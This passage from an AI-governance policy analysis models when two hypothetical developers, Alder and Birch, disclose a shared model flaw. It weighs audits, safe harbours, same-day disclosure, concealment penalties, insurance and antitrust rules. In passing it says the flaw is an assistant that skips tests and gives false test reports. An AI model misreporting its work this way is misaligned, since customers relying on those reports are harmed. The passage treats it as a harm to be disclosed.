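Rivals have also shared a good deal already. The Forum's members exchange information about vulnerabilities under rules that its lawyers designed to comply with antitrust law, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Those tests covered only public models. Felstead suggests the companies may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

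A lawsuit has added to the nervousness about antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

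The suit concerns the pace of development, not reports of flaws, and leaders who voice similar opinions in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. But a company's lawyers may advise it to have less contact with rivals while the case continues.

Supporters of an exemption can point to earlier laws. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies could exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without violating antitrust law. Felstead proposes a similar exemption for the risks of advanced AI. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research partnerships under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

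Regulators could instead issue guidance on what they regard as lawful. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead suggests restoring them with a section on AI safety. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

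Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than an exemption. But agencies can withdraw it, as they did in 2024, and it doesn't bind the courts or stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. An exemption could stop such suits, but it might protect too much. If it covered any agreement that companies described as a safety measure, Alder and Birch could defend an agreement to conceal a dangerous flaw as a way to keep it from attackers. A narrower exemption could let companies share information about a flaw without protecting any promise to hide it from a regulator or from customers.

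## Which combinations of rules make disclosure stable

Governments can change what Alder and Birch lose by staying silent or by disclosing. In the earlier case where silence suits both developers, the chance of exposure (q) is 10%. Each developer loses 100 if exposed (H), 30 if it discloses alone (F), 15 if both disclose (J), and 25 if it stays silent while its rival discloses (R). When both stay silent, each loses 10 on average, and they stay silent until that average, qH, exceeds F.

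### Changing one thing at a time

A yearly audit with an 11% chance of finding the flaw would be enough to double the chance of exposure to 20%. Each developer would then lose 20 by staying silent but would still lose 30 by disclosing first, so neither would want to go first.

A safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a good-faith report to punish whoever made it, might halve F to 15. A developer would still lose only 10 by staying silent, so this also fails to make disclosure stable.

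Together, the two rules make disclosure stable because each developer does better by disclosing, whatever the other does. If its rival stays silent, a developer loses 15 by disclosing and 20 by staying silent. If its rival discloses first, it loses 15 by following and 25 by staying silent.

Combining two rules that both raise q is less effective. If whistleblower protection added an independent 10% chance of the flaw coming out, q would be 19% without the audits and 28% with them. With both rules, the expected loss from silence would be 28, still slightly less than the loss from disclosing first.

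### One report, and everyone discloses

A regulator could also make every developer with the flaw disclose it on the same day, as the FDA can with drug warnings. The first to report would then lose J instead of F, which is enough to end the silence when q is 20% but not when it is 10%.

Even a small cost of reporting gives each developer a reason to leave it to the other. If a report costs 1 to prepare and q is 20%, reporting and waiting are equally good when the rival has an 80% chance of reporting. If each independently reports 80% of the time, there is a 4% chance that neither does. A small reward for the first report would solve this.

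A bigger problem is that Alder may not know whether Birch has the flaw. If Birch doesn't, Alder will disclose alone and lose 30. With q at 20%, Alder should report only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Birch shares the flaw.

The regulator also has to find out which other developers have the flaw. When one developer discloses, the regulator could require every competitor to run the test that exposed it. The table compares this duty to search with the other rules. Silence is stable wherever a developer would lose less by staying silent than by disclosing first.

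| Rule | What it changes | Average loss from silence | Loss from disclosing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Audits | q rises to 20% | 20 | 30 |
| Whistleblower protection | q rises to 19% | 19 | 30 |
| Safe harbour for developers | F falls to 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Same-day disclosure | The first to report loses J, not F | 10 | 15 |
| Duty to search once a rival discloses | The first discloser's loss falls from F to J if the rival has the flaw | 10 | 15 or 30 |
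| Penalty of 60 for concealment | H rises to 160, and R may rise | 16 | 30 |
| Immunity for confessing a pact | None of the five quantities | 10 | 30 |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | q rises to 28% | 28 | 30 |
| Audits and a safe harbour | q rises, F falls | 20 | 15 |
| Audits and same-day disclosure | q rises, J replaces F | 20 | 15 |
| Penalty and same-day disclosure | H rises, J replaces F | 16 | 15 |

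The audits in the table are ones with a real chance of finding what a developer is hiding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper suggests paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal what a company left out, so audits may need whistleblowers to raise q at all.

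### Punishing the flaw or punishing the silence

Heavier liability raises H, but it also raises F if courts punish flaws that developers disclose themselves. Suppose each developer must pay an extra 50 once its flaw becomes public, however that happens. Silence then costs 15 on average instead of 10, while disclosing first costs 80 instead of 30, so the advantage of silence grows from 20 to 65. Such liability may still be worthwhile because it encourages developers to prevent flaws, even though it makes them less willing to admit to any that remain.

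A penalty for concealment avoids this problem because only developers that knew of a flaw and hid it have to pay. But a penalty used alone must be very large to make silence cost more than disclosing first. It would have to exceed 200 if q is 10%, or 50 if q is 20%. A developer can't pay more than it has, so once the penalty reaches that limit, only a higher chance of exposure will help. The regulator also has to prove when the developer learned of the flaw, which requires dated records.

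In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled companies that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news. The threat led companies to publish good news less often, presumably because investors found their silence more reassuring. Marinovic and Varas still concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

### Developers that stop looking

A developer can avoid having to report a flaw by never looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and hides bad ones, and customers can't tell a company that is hiding bad results from one that never tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a company has to publish both good and bad results.

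For example, a developer might earn 100 if customers know its model is safe, 50 if they know it is flawed, and 70 if they know that nobody has tested it. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or flawed. Under compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests earns 75 on average, only 5 more than one that doesn't. Under voluntary disclosure, silent developers might earn 60, because customers suspect some of them of hiding bad results. A developer that tests then earns 100 if it discloses a good result and 60 if it hides a bad one. That averages 80, which is 20 more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs 10, the developer will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

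Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more good news, which can outweigh the harm from hidden bad news. But they assumed that every company sells a different product, so one company's results would not affect the others. That assumption fails when developers share a flaw, which strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure.

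Suppose five developers' models share a flaw, and any developer that looks for it will find it. Each has a 60% chance of looking if disclosure is voluntary and a 40% chance if it is compulsory. Under voluntary disclosure, developers that find the flaw repair their own models without telling the others, so an average of three models get repaired. Under compulsory disclosure, if any developer finds the flaw, all five learn of it and repair their models. There is a 92% chance that at least one looks, so the average is 4.6 repairs. With only two developers, the averages are 1.2 under voluntary disclosure and 1.28 under compulsory disclosure, so the rules do about equally well. Compulsory disclosure would produce fewer repairs than these figures suggest if each developer searched even less because it relied on its rivals to search.

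Polinsky and Shavell found that the choice between the rules doesn't matter under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. If customers can take precautions, and lose their claim when they don't, the company even gains by disclosing bad news. If Alder had to pay whenever its assistant skipped a test and a customer's program failed as a result, it would want customers to run their own tests. But this works only if customers can trace the failure to Alder and Alder can afford to pay.

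### A duty to search

A regulator could order developers to test their models, but it would have to know what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how limited such orders can be. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists fire but not how poisonous its smoke is.

Once one developer discloses a flaw, the regulator knows what to look for. It could send every competitor a test for the flaw and require the result within, say, 14 days. That seems feasible for a flaw that leaves traces in a developer's records, since Anthropic found its three break-ins within about a day of starting its review in July 2026. If the 14 days had begun when Anthropic published its account, Google would have had to report Gemini's break-ins by 13 August instead of confirming them on 18 September.

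Under this duty, developers might wait for a rival to do the expensive research, so outside testers would still have to find many flaws first. A developer could also publish dozens of trivial flaws to keep its competitors busy, so the regulator should decide which disclosures trigger the deadline.

### When compulsion beats choice

*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) provides another argument for compulsory disclosure. In its model, owners want to sell their companies to buyers who know less about them. More precise information makes a sale more likely, and because the companies' values are related, information about one also helps buyers value the others. Owners aren't paid for this benefit to others, so they disclose too little.

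Low and high disclosure can both be equilibria in this model. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4* that a required minimum level of disclosure can leave only the high-disclosure equilibrium. A rule against silence could do the same for Alder and Birch. Both would welcome the rule if q were 20%, but at 10% it would leave each of them 5 worse off, which would be a waste if the flaw harmed nobody else.

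Admati and Pfleiderer likewise found that required minimums and subsidies for disclosure sometimes make society better off, but not always, and that neither approach is always better than the other. According to the Stanford account, a single rule for all industries or countries could be worse than no rule. The companies in the model decide how precise their reports will be before they know whether the news is good or bad, so the results apply more directly to regular safety reports than to a flaw a developer has already found.

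### What a safe harbour should cover

A safe harbour can protect either developers that report their own flaws, which lowers F, or outsiders who look for flaws, which raises q. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for outsiders. An auditor whose report hurts a developer's share price could be sued for far more than its fee, so it may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Independent researchers also worry that developers will suspend their accounts.

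Under the proposal, the law would protect auditors and researchers from both if they test in good faith, disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any law passes. The paper also warns against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm that the audit should have caught.

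Brundage and colleagues are warier of protecting developers. They argue that giving a company a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They write that the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented, which does not describe Alder's false test reports.

Halving F without such a shield may be difficult. Suppose the 30 that Alder loses by disclosing alone consists of 15 in lost customers, 10 in compensation to customers whose programs failed, and 5 in fines. Cancelling the fines leaves F at 25, which is still more than silence costs when q is 20%. To bring F down to 15, the safe harbour would also have to cancel the compensation, leaving the victims to bear their own losses. Same-day disclosure works better with audits because it reduces the customers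 Alder loses to Birch without affecting the victims' claims.

Complete immunity from fines could also give developers less reason to be careful. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that someone who reports their own violation should pay slightly less than the average fine they would face by staying silent. If the fine is 40 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the reporter pays just under 4. Reporting is then worthwhile, but a careless developer still pays almost as much on average as before. The regulator also saves the expense of catching those who report. For Alder, though, the fine is only part of the harm from reporting, so a discount on it would not be enough.

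NASA's aviation reporting system protects only pilots who report an inadvertent violation within 10 days. A safe harbour for AI developers could likewise exclude deliberate violations and late reports, and end if the developer fails to warn its users. It should also cover developers that find a flaw during a compulsory search, because otherwise they would have a reason to search badly.

### Insurance and the dispute over liability

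Insurance can undo the effect of audits by lowering H. If a policy paid half the loss from exposure, Alder would expect to lose only 10 by staying silent, even with q at 20%. An insurer could prevent this by refusing to cover flaws that the developer knew about and hid.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for an AI insurance market. Its lead author works for a company in that business. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and also run a voluntary, anonymous database. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped their customers hide damaging information. Companies facing lawsuits may also hide what their investigators find, because it could be used to prove negligence. Trout and colleagues therefore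 want governments to change the rules on liability and on the evidence that companies must hand over in court.

Like Brundage and colleagues, Trout and colleagues oppose blanket immunity for companies that pass a certification. Several people worked on both papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The papers differ more on how much insurance can do. Brundage and colleagues think it suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Trout and colleagues think it could also help with catastrophes if developers insured one another through a jointly owned company and governments covered the largest losses.

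One proposed rule would make the rest of the industry pay when a developer can't cover the harm it has caused. American nuclear power works similarly: insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government is the last resort. A developer that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster would have a strong reason to warn that competitor about a dangerous flaw. But once people had been harmed, both companies would gain if the victims never learned the cause.

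Scholars also disagree about punitive damages, which courts award to punish a company rather than compensate its victims. Some would limit or ban them to make AI risks easier to insure. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would expand them, so that a developer that narrowly avoids a catastrophe pays for the risk it took. If this applied to near misses that developers reported voluntarily, few developers would report them. Courts could instead reserve the extra damages for near misses that a developer concealed, which would raise H but not F.

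### Too many reports, and developers beyond reach

A penalty for concealment encourages developers to report everything. With a penalty of 60 and a 10% chance of exposure, hiding a serious flaw costs 6 on average in penalties alone. If sending a report costs 0.1, a developer will report any problem with more than about a 2% chance of being serious. A regulator might then receive 5,000 reports a year, of which 10 are serious. If it had time to investigate only 200, chosen at random, it would find a serious one about every two and a half years.

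Regulators can do better than choosing reports at random. If each report includes a test, they can run it automatically on every model they have access to and start with the failures that appear in several models. Matching reports from two developers also deserve priority, because they suggest a shared flaw.

Developers outside the scheme are harder to deal with. If a foreign rival has the same flaw but doesn't have to disclose it, customers may leave Alder and Birch for that rival. J might then rise from 15 to 22, and audits with same-day disclosure would no longer work. A government can require foreign developers to join the scheme if they want to sell in its market. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, though they acknowledge that some developers don't sell to governments. They leave open how to handle the political obstacles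 to auditing in countries such as China.

Models with openly released weights are easier to include in one respect, because a regulator can download them, run the test and publish the results without the developer's help. Repairing copies that people have already downloaded is harder.

### Setting rules without knowing the odds

No regulator knows q or H precisely. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts about estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. Nobody can check such estimates against past catastrophes, because none has happened, and records of near misses are poor. Many methods consider only some of the ways things could go wrong, so they produce lower bounds on the risk. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers can set prices partly from models' test results, but Jackson and colleagues caution that test results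 don't translate directly into real-world risk. They call for independent evaluation and for tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. Compulsory reports of near misses would provide some of the missing data.

Jackson and colleagues add that the same measures can work best in different rough models, even when the models' estimates of the damage differ widely. For Alder and Birch, combining audits with a rule that makes disclosing first cheaper works better than either measure alone across a wide range of figures. It is less certain that the combination is enough, because doubling q and halving F ends the silence only if F was originally less than four times qH.

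If the flaw's original chance of exposure were 5% instead of 10%, doubling it would make the expected loss from silence only 10. A developer that disclosed first would lose 15 with either a safe harbour or same-day disclosure, so both developers would stay silent. Adding a penalty of 60 for concealment would raise the expected loss from silence to 16, just enough to make them disclose.
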